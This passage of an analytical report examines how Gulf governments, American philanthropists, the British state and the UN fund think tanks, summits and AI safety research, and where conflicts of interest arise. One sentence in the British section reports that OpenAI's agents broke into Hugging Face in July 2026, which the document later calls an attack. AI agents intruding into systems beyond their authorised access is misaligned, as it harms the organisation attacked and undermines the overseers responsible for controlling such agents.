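Private donors can apply the same pressure. Bahaa Hariri, the son of a former Lebanese prime minister, paid to create a Middle East centre at the Atlantic Council, which Michele Dunne ran. In 2013 she urged the Senate to suspend military aid to Egypt, and Hariri telephoned the council to complain. She left four months later. The council's chief executive, Frederick Kempe, said that he had never tried to change anyone's position on Hariri's behalf and that Dunne left partly because she preferred research to management. The complaint and her departure are on record, but a causal link between them is an inference.

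### The UAE and the drone study

Comparable papers about the UAE became public only because hackers stole emails from an account that Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, used for official business, and gave them to journalists in 2017. The Intercept's *Hacked Emails Show UAE Building Close Relationship With D.C. Think Tanks* (2017) used the emails to trace a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank founded by former Clinton administration officials.

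The study concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries to limit exports of missiles and large drones. The Obama administration had relied on it to block some weapons sales to the UAE. In June 2016 Michèle Flournoy, the chief executive of CNAS, sent Otaiba a proposal to examine what the UAE would gain and lose by joining, and asked him to say "whether this is what you had in mind". In July she told him the work would cost $250,000, and CNAS billed the embassy for that amount the next day. The Institute for Gulf Affairs, a Washington research group, published the bill as *Invoice* (2017).

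CNAS sent Otaiba the private study in February 2017. He thanked its authors in May and wrote that it would "help push the debate in the right direction". In June CNAS published its own paper on drone exports, which argued that American reluctance to sell drones harmed the United States because some buyers, including the UAE, bought them from China instead.

CNAS confirmed the payment. Its spokesman, Neal Urwitz, said that both papers expressed the scholars' own views, that the money had also supported an existing project on drones, and that CNAS named the UAE as a donor on its website and in testimony to Congress. He described CNAS experts' trips to the UAE as fact-finding missions like those dozens of countries organise. According to a memo for one such trip in 2017, the embassy was paying about $150,000 for the group's business-class fares.

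The emails show that a government discussed a question with a think tank, paid for the answer and found it useful, but not that anyone changed a conclusion to please Otaiba. Showing that would take evidence such as an earlier draft with a different conclusion. If CNAS was already working on drones, its scholars may have held their view before the embassy paid them. Otaiba remarked that drone manufacturers were pushing for a similar conclusion, so the advice also suited American arms companies.

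The case also shows a weakness in donor lists. According to Inkstick's *Think Tanks Under the Foreign Influence*, CNAS listed the UAE as giving between $100,000 and $250,000 in each of its 2016 and 2017 financial years, so the two-year total could be anywhere from $200,000 to $500,000. More importantly, readers of the public paper could not learn from the donor list that the UAE had also bought a private study on the same subject.

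### The dispute over chips for the Gulf

In May 2025 the UAE announced plans to buy 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 to 2027, or up to 1.5 million in all, according to the Congressional Research Service. As in the argument over drone sales, a Gulf state wants American technology that Washington restricts, and supporters of the sale warn that China will benefit if Washington refuses.

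In his primer for the Middle East Institute, Soliman argues for selling to the Gulf because it has the money and energy to expand America's AI industry faster than America could alone. He adds that data centres running on American chips and cloud software would spread American technical standards through the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa, leaving less room for Chinese suppliers. His support is conditional on Washington shaping the rules, supplying the processors and securing the data centres' software.

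Opponents worry most about China's access to the technology. Middle East Eye reported that some American officials were concerned about the UAE's close ties to China, particularly in technology. In his 2025 memo, Amodei raised the separate danger that a host government could seize the equipment.

The strength of Soliman's case depends partly on whether the Gulf has a real alternative. The UAE was able to buy Chinese drones, but advanced AI chips are harder to replace because, as Soliman writes, only a handful of firms and countries can make them. He says the Gulf states could still pursue their plans with Beijing's help, but calls that path longer and more complex. The worse the Chinese alternative is, the more Washington can demand in return for its chips, and the less it risks by refusing to sell them.

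Soliman's point about scarcity can also support the other side. If computing power is scarce and increasingly determines which countries have influence, a chip in Abu Dhabi is one that an American data centre does not have. Soliman answers that Gulf money and electricity enlarge the total supply. That is plausible where a lack of electricity and money limits construction, but much less so where chips are scarce. It also matters whether Washington could enforce its conditions once the equipment is on another state's territory.

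War has since added a physical risk. Soliman's primer appeared on 26 February 2026, two days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander 2026), a working paper from Rice University's Baker Institute, Iran retaliated against targets that included American-operated data centres in the Gulf. Alexander had finished a broadly optimistic draft before the war and added a section on the new dangers, but he still expects the Gulf to be prominent in AI.

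### Who pays for the advice

Four works on the subject differ in their positions, their funding and how much they reveal about it.

| Work | Position on AI in the Gulf | State money behind the institution | Does the work name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soliman, Middle East Institute, 2026 | Make AI deals with the Gulf on American terms | UAE embassy and Saudi Aramco, in 2021 | Not in its introduction or its account of Gulf AI strategy |
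| Alexander, Baker Institute, 2026 | The Gulf remains well placed despite the war | None named on the title page | Title page names no funder of any kind |
| Congressional Research Service | Describes the chip plan and takes no side | US Congress | Yes, in the service's own name |
| Amodei's memo, Anthropic, 2025 | Large data centres in the Gulf are dangerous | Abu Dhabi shareholder since 2024; Qatari and further Emirati investment after the memo | It discusses seeking Gulf money, but Amodei wrote it for staff |

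The Middle East Institute has a clear conflict of interest on chip exports. The UAE embassy was by far its largest donor in 2021, and the UAE gains if Washington takes Soliman's advice. The Think Tank Funding Tracker lists at least $13.7 million from foreign governments for the institute, compared with $3.2 million for CNAS and $2.2 million for CSIS. Readers could better judge the primer if it listed the funding alongside its argument.

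None of this shows that the money shaped Soliman's conclusions. The Trump administration also supports the sales, American chipmakers profit from them, and people who specialise in the Gulf may favour closer ties before anyone pays them. According to Alexander, Soliman has argued that the Gulf states should share AI infrastructure and investment funds, though Alexander sees no sign that they will. The UAE is spending heavily to lead the region, so it has little obvious reason to want that advice. This is modest evidence that Soliman does not simply repeat what the embassy wants to hear.

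Alexander includes some criticism, writing that dependence on a few officials and royals can waste capital on unproductive projects and lead to sudden policy reversals. In his economic analysis, he takes the states' point of view more than their workers'. He expects AI to be more clearly beneficial in the Gulf than in most countries, partly because it can reduce the need for low-skilled foreign labour, which benefits governments but perhaps not the migrants who lose their jobs. An economist with no Gulf funding could easily frame the question the same way.

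Anthropic is a company, not a think tank, but it is the best example of an organisation with Gulf money arguing against Gulf interests on AI. It opposed large data centres in the region even though one of its shareholders was tied to Mubadala. It had little obligation to that shareholder, which had bought non-voting shares from FTX. A think tank whose largest yearly gift came from an embassy would risk much more by taking the same position.

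Think tanks that criticize Gulf states can be just as hard to check for conflicts of interest. The Washington Institute for Near East Policy, which has written about American concerns over G42's ties to China, does not disclose its donors, according to Responsible Statecraft. Its representatives nevertheless testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee five times in one week.

In *Financial Information*, CSIS promises to disclose support for a specific project on the publication itself, which is more useful than a yearly list alone. A reader of a report on chip exports would then learn whether a government had paid for it. The practice is weaker for general support, because a scholar whose salary comes from unrestricted money can write about the UAE without any donor's name appearing on the report. CSIS's *Our Donors* confirms that the centre takes unrestricted money and endowment gifts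 as well as project funding.

The sums are very small compared with what the funders have at stake. Alexander estimates that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more, and Abu Dhabi plans a five-gigawatt campus. The $3.1 million that the UAE gave American think tanks in 2024 is about 0.03% of the low estimate for one gigawatt. Chip and cloud companies could also decide that donations to think tanks are small compared with their stakes, and the tracker would miss most of what they gave.

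## Summits, advisory boards and public awareness work

When a government pays a think tank, the result is usually a report that outsiders can compare with the funder's interests, but a conference the government hosts may leave no such record. The host chooses the speakers, subjects and panel chairs, sets the length of each panel, and often covers flights and hotels. It also benefits from its guests' standing, because being photographed with a famous scientist makes a minister look good regardless of what the scientist said.

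A government that hosts an event on AI can steer the discussion by choosing who speaks, without paying for a finding or censoring a speech. Suppose a ministry plans a day on the dangers of AI and lists 20 experts it might invite, five of whom usually talk about governments that use AI to watch their citizens. The ministry invites ten of the other 15 and gives them panels on fraud, jobs and cyberattacks. All ten say what they believe, but the audience hears nothing about state surveillance. An outsider would need the original list of 20 to show that the ministry steered the discussion.

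### The World Governments Summit

UAE ministers run the World Governments Summit, an annual meeting in Dubai. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the cabinet affairs minister, chairs it, and Omar AlOlama, the AI minister, is vice-chair. More than 6,250 people, including over 700 chief executives, attended the 2026 meeting, according to *Global tech leaders debate trajectory of Artificial Intelligence at World Governments Summit* (2026), by the news agency WAM. The article does not give the meeting's cost or identify who paid for guests' travel.

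AlOlama moderated a debate there called "Where Is AI Heading?" between Joseph Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, and Chamath Palihapitiya, an American investor. They discussed national control over AI, open-source models and whether the boom in AI investment is a bubble. WAM reported no discussion of surveillance, repression or the risk of people losing control of AI systems. AlOlama's job includes promoting the UAE's AI industry, and an independent moderator might have asked about these subjects. Still, this was one of more than 445 sessions in the programme, by The National's (2026) count.

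Other accounts of the summit are similarly upbeat. Entarabi's *Global Officials and Experts* (2026), from a minor regional outlet, reports that speakers on the future of government agreed that AI was no threat to government work. Zawya (2026) carried a press release crediting a closed-door session with strengthening the UAE's role as a "global convenor for AI governance". One participant, Badr Jafar, said the challenge was a "lack of alignment". He was referring to cooperation between governments, charities and business, not to the AI safety problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

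Guests in Dubai can still say alarming things about AI. Whitfield Diffie, an American cryptographer, spoke at a gathering of prize-winning scientists that UAE leaders opened just before the summit. He saw no movement towards guardrails that would put safety above obedience, and said people were now debating whether autonomous drones should be allowed to kill without asking a higher authority. The National (2026) printed his remarks despite its ties to the UAE's leadership. In the quoted passage he did not criticise any particular government, so it does not show how the hosts would treat a speaker who criticised theirs.

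### Saudi Arabia's conferences

PIF, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, launched the Future Investment Initiative (FII) in Riyadh in 2017. In 2019, a royal decree set up the FII Institute to run the conference, according to PIF's *About FII Institute*. The king also appoints the institute's trustees by decree, and the FII Institute lists PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, as their chairman. The Saudi ambassador to Washington and Matteo Renzi, a former Italian prime minister, are also trustees. Companies help fund the conference, so not all the money spent on guests comes from the state. The Japanese bank Mizuho, for example, sponsored the October 2025 meeting, according to the FII Institute.

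That meeting was largely about AI. FII Institute's *FII9 Day 3* (2025) reports that 52% of the speakers came from the technology sector and that the conference ended on a "message of optimism and determination". FII Institute's *FII9 Agenda* (2025) does raise some risks, asking how to innovate responsibly without creating new inefficiencies, dependencies and imbalances in the global economy. Those are mostly risks to investors and national economies. Al Majalla's *FII draws up roadmap for responsible investment and AI* also lists "digital justice" among the topics, which could mean citizens' rights against the state or something less contentious.

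A fuller record survives of an FII conference in Miami in February 2025, with PIF as founding partner. FII Institute's *Invest with Purpose* (2025), the programme, lists four AI sessions on the main stage by mid-afternoon of the first full day:

- Saudi Arabia's AI plans, which the programme calls "the textbook for how to develop a successful national AI mindset"
- how companies can earn money from AI
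- trust and security, mainly the protection of businesses and digital identities
- whether computing infrastructure can keep up with demand

None of the four descriptions mentions government surveillance. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, shared a panel with the head of the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence. Presenters from the American channels CNN and CNBC moderated other sessions, which can make a sponsored event look more like journalism than it is.

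The programme is on a US government website because the event firm Richard Attias & Associates filed it there. The firm's *Exhibit B to Registration Statement* (2025) lists the FII Institute as its foreign principal under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Disclosures under the same law show that in January 2026 Prosek, a public relations firm, offered an American reporter an interview with Richard Attias, then the institute's acting chief executive, about AI as a "coworker" and its place in business strategy (Prosek, 2026). An article based on such an interview might quote him as an expert on AI without telling readers that a public relations firm had offered the interview.

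Saudi Arabia's AI authority, SDAIA, organises a separate Global AI Summit under the patronage of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. SDAIA's *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action* (2024) reports that the 2024 edition drew more than 30,000 delegates. SDAIA planned the next edition for 15–17 September 2026 but postponed it by a year. Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026) reports that SDAIA's international partners had asked for more time to discuss the programme because AI was changing so fast. FII's tenth Riyadh conference has also moved to 2027. Arab News' *Future Investment Initiative sets new dates for postponed 10th edition* (2026) put that decision in the context of security risks and disrupted travel in the region.

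In the week when the Global AI Summit should have taken place, SDAIA hosted a forum on AI ethics in Riyadh with UNESCO, on behalf of the Saudi government. More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). Asa Regner, UNESCO's deputy director-general, warned that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, called for accountable AI but said countries should fit their policies to "their own national priorities and cultural contexts", according to Global Times' *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

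Alghamdi's formula has a reasonable meaning, since an Arabic-speaking country may need different safeguards from an English-speaking one. It would also suit a government that does not want outsiders to judge how it treats dissidents. The forum shows that Saudi officials are willing to discuss AI ethics with an outside co-host. A session on how the Saudi police use AI, with a Saudi critic on the panel, would be a much harder test of that willingness.

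### The World Economic Forum's centre in Abu Dhabi

In January 2026, MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's state-funded AI university, signed a renewable three-year agreement with the World Economic Forum (WEF), the Swiss organisation that runs the annual Davos meeting. The agreement sets up an Abu Dhabi Centre for Intelligent Future as part of the WEF's network of technology centres.

According to Dubai Media Office's *MBZUAI, WEF announce cooperation agreement*, the centre will support research, help develop rules for AI and speed up its adoption. The centre's staff will join WEF fellowships and projects, and the two sides will publish joint reports and hold sessions at WEF events. The WEF will give the centre access to its AI communities and digital platforms and help spread the centre's research abroad.

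The announcement does not include the funder's name or the amount. Abu Dhabi probably covers much of the cost through MBZUAI's budget, but this is an inference. Even if the WEF contributes no cash, its involvement is valuable to the UAE because a report on AI policy will reach more officials under the WEF's name than under the university's alone.

Al Gergawi attended the signing as a UAE minister and also belongs to the WEF's leadership council. His two posts would conflict in any WEF decision about the centre's renewal or its reports. The announcement includes a promised role for civil society but no mention of surveillance, political repression or human rights. One of the centre's stated aims is to make the UAE and its region more competitive in AI. A centre with that aim can do good work on topics such as safety tests for hospitals, but it has little reason to study police cameras in Abu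 Dhabi.

### Sam Altman and NEOM

An advisory board ties a respected person to a project for longer than a speech does. NEOM, the planned Saudi city, named Sam Altman as an adviser in October 2018, when he ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator and had already co-founded OpenAI. The crown prince, who chairs NEOM, had earlier dined with Altman and other investors on a visit to Silicon Valley, according to a 2024 Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal. The dinner may have helped NEOM recruit him, though the article does not link the two.

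After Saudi agents killed Khashoggi that month, Altman said he would suspend his involvement with the board "until the facts regarding Jamal Khashoggi’s disappearance are known". The heads of Uber and SoftBank pulled out of that year's FII conference. Altman's wording allowed him to return later, but he stepped back when doing so was most embarrassing to NEOM and many investors still wanted Saudi money.

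NEOM could benefit from Altman's name without much of his technical advice, because other technology investors could see from his involvement that credible people took the project seriously. The seat offered Altman access to a government with a great deal to invest. Nothing about the episode shows that it affected OpenAI's safety research. A conflict of interest would have arisen if he had stayed on the board and then had to judge one of NEOM's AI systems, or if OpenAI had sought Saudi investment while he was advising a Saudi project.

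Altman later looked for money elsewhere in the Gulf, and by 2024 he had made at least four fundraising trips to the UAE for a data-centre company, according to the Sun Journal's article. "The Khashoggi era is over," an unnamed venture capitalist told its reporters.

### Who pays for public warnings about AI

The best-documented funding for public warnings about AI comes from American philanthropists. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism gives grants to reporters and pays the salaries of fellows at outlets such as Bloomberg, The Guardian and TIME. Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker, is a significant supporter of the center.

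The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile opinion piece, puts Tarbell's average grant at more than $7,600 per article and the largest at $20,000. At that average, $1 million would pay for about 130 articles. Tarbell says that donors are not involved, that outside judges score the applications and that every funded article discloses the grant. The Dossier replies that whoever chooses which pitches to fund has already shaped the coverage, and that Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree.

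The Dossier acknowledges that there is no public memo giving Tarbell's reporters orders. Tarbell's firewall protects an article once a reporter has the grant, but does nothing for a reporter whose idea Tarbell turned down. A ministry choosing speakers for a summit can exclude people in the same way. The summit's host also controls the stage, whereas a separate news organisation decides whether to publish a Tarbell-funded article.

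State money also reaches organisations that report on AI. TIME held an AI awards gala in Dubai during the 2025 World Governments Summit. The head of the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body, hosted it, according to The Circuit's *Dubai Future Foundation’s Belhoul goes full speed ahead*. TIME has also taken Tarbell fellows, which links it to donors worried about AI. Neither the gala nor the fellowships show that its coverage changed.

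SDAIA sponsored an October 2026 forum in Riyadh on AI and the economy. The Saudi newspaper AlEqtisadiah organised the forum and planned to launch its first documentary there. Arab News' *AlEqtisadiah to launch inaugural Riyadh forum on AI and economic transformation* (2026) lists the forum's sponsors but does not identify who paid for the film or describe its subject. Calling it a state-funded film about AI risk would require evidence of its funding and subject, such as a production contract and the film itself. Any claim that NEOM or a Gulf fund pays for online channels, fellowships or campaigns about AI risk needs the same kind of evidence.

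David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a much broader accusation in November 2025, writing that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with $1 billion from wealthy donors. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. She names Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried as the main donors. All four are private individuals, so the accusation does not concern Gulf money.

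The donors are real, and Weiss-Blatt has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. But her $1 billion figure covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, including technical research, so the amount spent on persuading the public must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

As evidence that the persuasion worked, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. This does not establish that the persuasion caused the gap, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how much the government controls what people read about AI. A better test would compare American opinion before and after the donors began spending, or people who had seen the campaigns with people who had not.

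Several of the donors belong to the effective altruism movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. If he is right, the donors' message cannot explain most of the distrust, though it may have added to it. He also said that wealthy people's belief in a risk is no argument against the risk. A spokesperson for Coefficient said it supported nonpartisan work on AI's dangers because it also wanted AI's benefits.

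Sacks had his own interests, since he came from venture capital and favoured very light regulation, which public distrust makes harder to defend. His theory would also apply to messages he likes. If $1 billion can turn Americans against AI, the money that PIF and its corporate partners spend on conferences promoting optimism should be able to win some of them back.

### Reputation laundering

Critics call it "reputation laundering" when a government uses respected guests and institutions to distract from its abuses. At Davos in 2024, the UAE put up a white pavilion with the slogan "Tolerant Nations Are Global". El Mahdi El Mhamdi, an AI security researcher at the École Polytechnique in France, criticized the region's governments for their record of cyberwarfare and spying on civilians. "Anyone seeing AI companies team up with dictatorships is right to be concerned," he said in the article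 that the Sun Journal reprinted.

Attendance at FII appears to fit the charge, since business leaders boycotted the conference in 2018 and more than 9,000 delegates came in 2025. But the same article explains Silicon Valley's return to the Gulf more simply: technology shares had fallen, many investors had left China, and AI required enormous sums for chips and electricity. Many of the delegates may have come for Saudi money while thinking no better of the Saudi government than they did in 2018. Surveying guests before and after a conference could help distinguish between the two explanations.

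The case for holding AI safety discussions outside the West is strong, because most of the people AI will affect live there and Western governments have their own reasons to avoid certain subjects, such as military use. FII made this argument in 2023, when it adopted a resolution on AI risks that promised to bring "East, West and Global South" together (FII Institute, *Future Investment Initiative Institute To Address Global AI Risks*, 2023). Alibaba's chairman did appear on stage with an American investor in Dubai, and Chinese and American AI companies have few public occasions to talk.

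But most of that case applies equally to a meeting in Nairobi or Delhi. The Gulf's particular advantages are its money, large data centres and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. These make it a useful place for Americans and Chinese to discuss how to prevent accidents with powerful AI systems, a subject on which the hosts have little to hide. It is a poor place to discuss surveillance, because the UAE has barred or jailed academics who touched on sensitive subjects.

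An invited expert can learn something about how the host chooses subjects by paying her own fare and proposing a talk on how the host government uses AI to monitor its critics. If the organisers accept, the audience hears something it might otherwise have missed. If they refuse, she can publish the emails as direct evidence of how they chose.

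## Governments and the United Nations as funders of AI safety work

Like Gulf governments, democratic governments fund AI safety research while also pursuing economic growth, military strength and good relations with AI companies. Britain is a useful case because it has published the rules of its main grant programme and members of its parliament ask questions about the programme. The United Nations (UN) set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025 and had to find donors for it.

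### What Britain wants from AI

The British government backs AI companies as well as safety research. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*, a minister described a sovereign AI unit with up to £500 million to advance the country's strategic interests by supporting promising companies. A government that backs companies wants them to succeed, but safety research could lead to strict rules that reduce their sales.

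An investment fund of this kind can also create conflicts of interest for its managers. Experienced investors often come from private firms that own shares in start-ups, and they may keep a claim on those firms' profits after they leave. If the state then invests in one of the same start-ups, the manager's former colleagues gain, and the manager may too. A shared history alone is weak evidence of favouritism, because the few people who know how to choose young AI companies tend to like the same ones. Better evidence would be the dates of the investments, the manager's remaining financial interests and any record of recusals.

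National security is another motive. In July 2025 the technology secretary wrote to the chair of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposing that it shift its focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reproduces a Lords answer from that November in which a minister described the letter. A peer had asked how the government would protect the institute's other AI research. No Gulf government has left as plain a public record of trying to redirect an AI research institute, but Gulf governments would rarely have to explain such an attempt to a parliament.

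Britain also relies on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked whether ministers still thought the companies' voluntary commitments were enough. As long as the government depends on those commitments, it has a reason not to offend the companies that make them.

In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department that funded Britain's AI Security Institute and began to set up one that combines science with business and trade, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, said such a reorganisation would take 12 months, "an eternity in AI". Ministers responsible for trade may also be keener than their predecessors on research that helps British companies.

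### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund work on making AI systems do what people intend. The project began with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants. The institute's list of backers includes public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia; the companies OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services; and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. It includes no Gulf government or fund.

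The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists the amount of only one contribution, OpenAI's £5.6 million. That is about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million that new partners brought in. Without the other amounts, outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining £21.4 million came from governments and how much from companies.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains how the first round worked:

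1. The institute's research sponsors judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity.
2. The sponsors spent about three weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets.
3. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full applications.
4. A selection board made the final decisions.

The institute promised to consider conflicts of interest from the start, and it kept sponsors off the final panel in case they favoured applicants they had helped. But it cut more than 800 applications to 101 before this independent panel assessed any, and 60 of the 101 won grants. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections therefore came while the institute's own sponsors were judging short proposals, although some of those applicants may have failed basic eligibility checks.

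Government priorities can shape the research at that early stage without anyone behaving improperly. One of the programme's two main questions is how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", so a proposal to study how AI used by police affects protesters might score badly for relevance.

The first-round rules let some funding partners score applications by additional methods, but do not name those partners or specify whether a company can choose the projects its money supports. An AI developer that scored proposals for commercial usefulness could pass over a study designed to expose a flaw in its own training methods. OpenAI and Microsoft joined after the institute wrote these rules, so their terms may differ.

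The publication rules protect researchers less than MIT's standing rules, which give sponsors no right to influence findings. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, the institute said it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the project type and funder. It expected standard grant terms to generally apply, with possible extra limits on commercial or sensitive information where venture capital was involved. Recipients own what they invent, but the programme gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, perhaps including its partner companies.

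The institute also monitors the work closely. It normally pays monthly, after researchers have done the work and reported on their milestones, and it typically expects a monthly call with the research sponsor. This is good practice with public money, but it limits researchers' day-to-day freedom.

Even so, a company's money probably harms independence less here than in a direct grant. A researcher who embarrassed OpenAI would apply to the institute for more money, not to OpenAI, and the institute has other backers. Anthropic accepted similar reasoning when it conceded that pooled or government funding would be better for its evaluators than funding from Anthropic.

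### Overlapping roles in Britain

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, is one of seven expert advisers meant to guide the Alignment Project's "direction and research focus". LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, won one of the first 60 grants. The grant supports "Scientist AI", a system in which one component generates hypotheses and another checks them. The training is intended to make the checker less likely to pursue goals of its own.

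*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines the government's answers in the Lords about this arrangement. LawZero was to receive up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff and overheads. That is well above the average grant, which would be £450,000 even if the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects. The money goes to LawZero rather than to Bengio personally, and the government said the advisers had "no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions".

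The government did not answer the part of the question about which interests the advisers had declared and how they had recused themselves in the first round. Kahl points out that keeping advisers out of grant decisions doesn't stop them from shaping the priorities that others use to make those decisions. The institute announced the advisers on the day it opened the competition, so they could have influenced the first round's priorities only if it had consulted them earlier. It has not said whether it did.

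LawZero's project would fit almost any list of alignment priorities, so its success needs no special explanation. The gap in the government's answer is a failure of disclosure, not evidence that Bengio did anything wrong. Kahl likewise describes his points as questions for the institution rather than allegations against Bengio.

Britain had also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. In April 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, to provide staff for the report. Officials prepared a conflict-of-interest assessment, as the law requires. When a peer asked to see the assessment or a summary of it, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed.

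A more direct conflict involves the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that backs the Alignment Project. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep his public post. Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a September letter to the AI minister. She chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) inquiries.

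Onwurah asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to manage. The question matters here because much of ARIA's research involves AI, so Clifford, its chair, might have to withdraw from a large part of its business. He could also learn commercially useful information before any decision reached the board. His two posts link ARIA and Anthropic, which both back the Alignment Project, but there is no evidence that he has influenced the project's grants.

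### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the technology's benefits and risks for governments. It has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after reviews by several UN bodies, according to Euronews (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the list, and the General Assembly appointed the members for three years from February 2026. No single government could put its own candidate on the panel, though each could vote on the list.

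The panel began work without secure funding. The General Assembly had told Guterres to support it "within existing resources". At a press conference that month, a reporter reminded him that the UN was running out of money, and he replied that he was sure funding could be found for a purpose of global interest. Because the governments that created the panel had not funded it properly, it depended on voluntary donors. By July these included the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy.

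The members serve in a personal capacity, but some work for organisations with a strong interest in the findings. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a Slovak news agency report, identifies Joëlle Barral as a research head at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as a principal scientist at Microsoft. Some members have ties to governments. IDRC, a Canadian state research funder, counts three members among the research partners of a programme it runs with Britain's foreign ministry.

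Panel members are also unpaid, according to Citizen Portal's account of a UN briefing, which appears to be machine-written and may contain errors. If they are unpaid, members depend on their regular employers for income, so for some of them those employers' interests matter more than those of the panel's donors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists one member from the UAE, Tuka Alhanai. The UAE is not a named donor, and her nationality is not evidence that its government directs her.

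Other bodies have adopted or proposed stricter rules about industry ties. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires experts on its scientific panel to show independence from any provider of AI systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise for the UN, with no more than three industry-linked experts in each working group. Excluding them entirely would avoid the most obvious conflicts but also remove some of the people who know most about how companies build AI.

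### Criticism from Umeå and Byline Times

In July 2026 five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the panel's first report named the donors without disclosing how much each gave, whether in cash or in kind, and on what conditions. The report also contained no declarations of the members' interests. They wrote in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that these omissions were "not evidence of capture" but a reason to publish itemised information.

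As with FAR.AI's list of supporters, the donors' names alone do not show whether the panel depends mainly on one donor. If it does, that donor could stop the work by withdrawing its funding.

Tucker and colleagues also questioned the panel's choice of subjects. They found that it gave much more attention to advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to existing inequalities, and that this matched the research interests of some prominent members. The match is weaker evidence of a problem, because experts may study a subject because it is important. The Hugging Face attack that same month made the panel's emphasis look more reasonable, but it was no substitute for the explanation Tucker and colleagues had requested of how the panel ranked its priorities.

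The critics have interests too, which they disclosed below the article. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the European Union helps fund the group's laboratory. Their complaint that the report neglected existing rules such as the EU's AI Act suits that funder.

They also recommended a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which they said sat inside the UN's digital technology office. Guterres had described a somewhat broader arrangement, with staff from that office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union working under his special envoy, Amandeep Gill. Either way, UN officials support a panel whose advice can affect the UN's own role. According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, the panel proposed a UN-facilitated Global AI Fund in July. The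 fund may be a good idea, but it would give the UN more influence.

Ahmed (2026) made a more serious charge in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, published by the British news outlet Byline Times on 25 September. He alleged that the panel had close ties to people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. In doing so, the UN did not confirm the whole allegation or admit that the ties affected anyone's judgement.

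The panel has at least one publicly documented indirect tie to an Anthropic investor. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, is also co-president of LawZero, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. LawZero's first backers included Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. This tie is fairly distant, since a donation to LawZero does not give Bengio any Anthropic shares. Barral has a closer tie because her employer's parent company, Google, is among Anthropic's largest shareholders.

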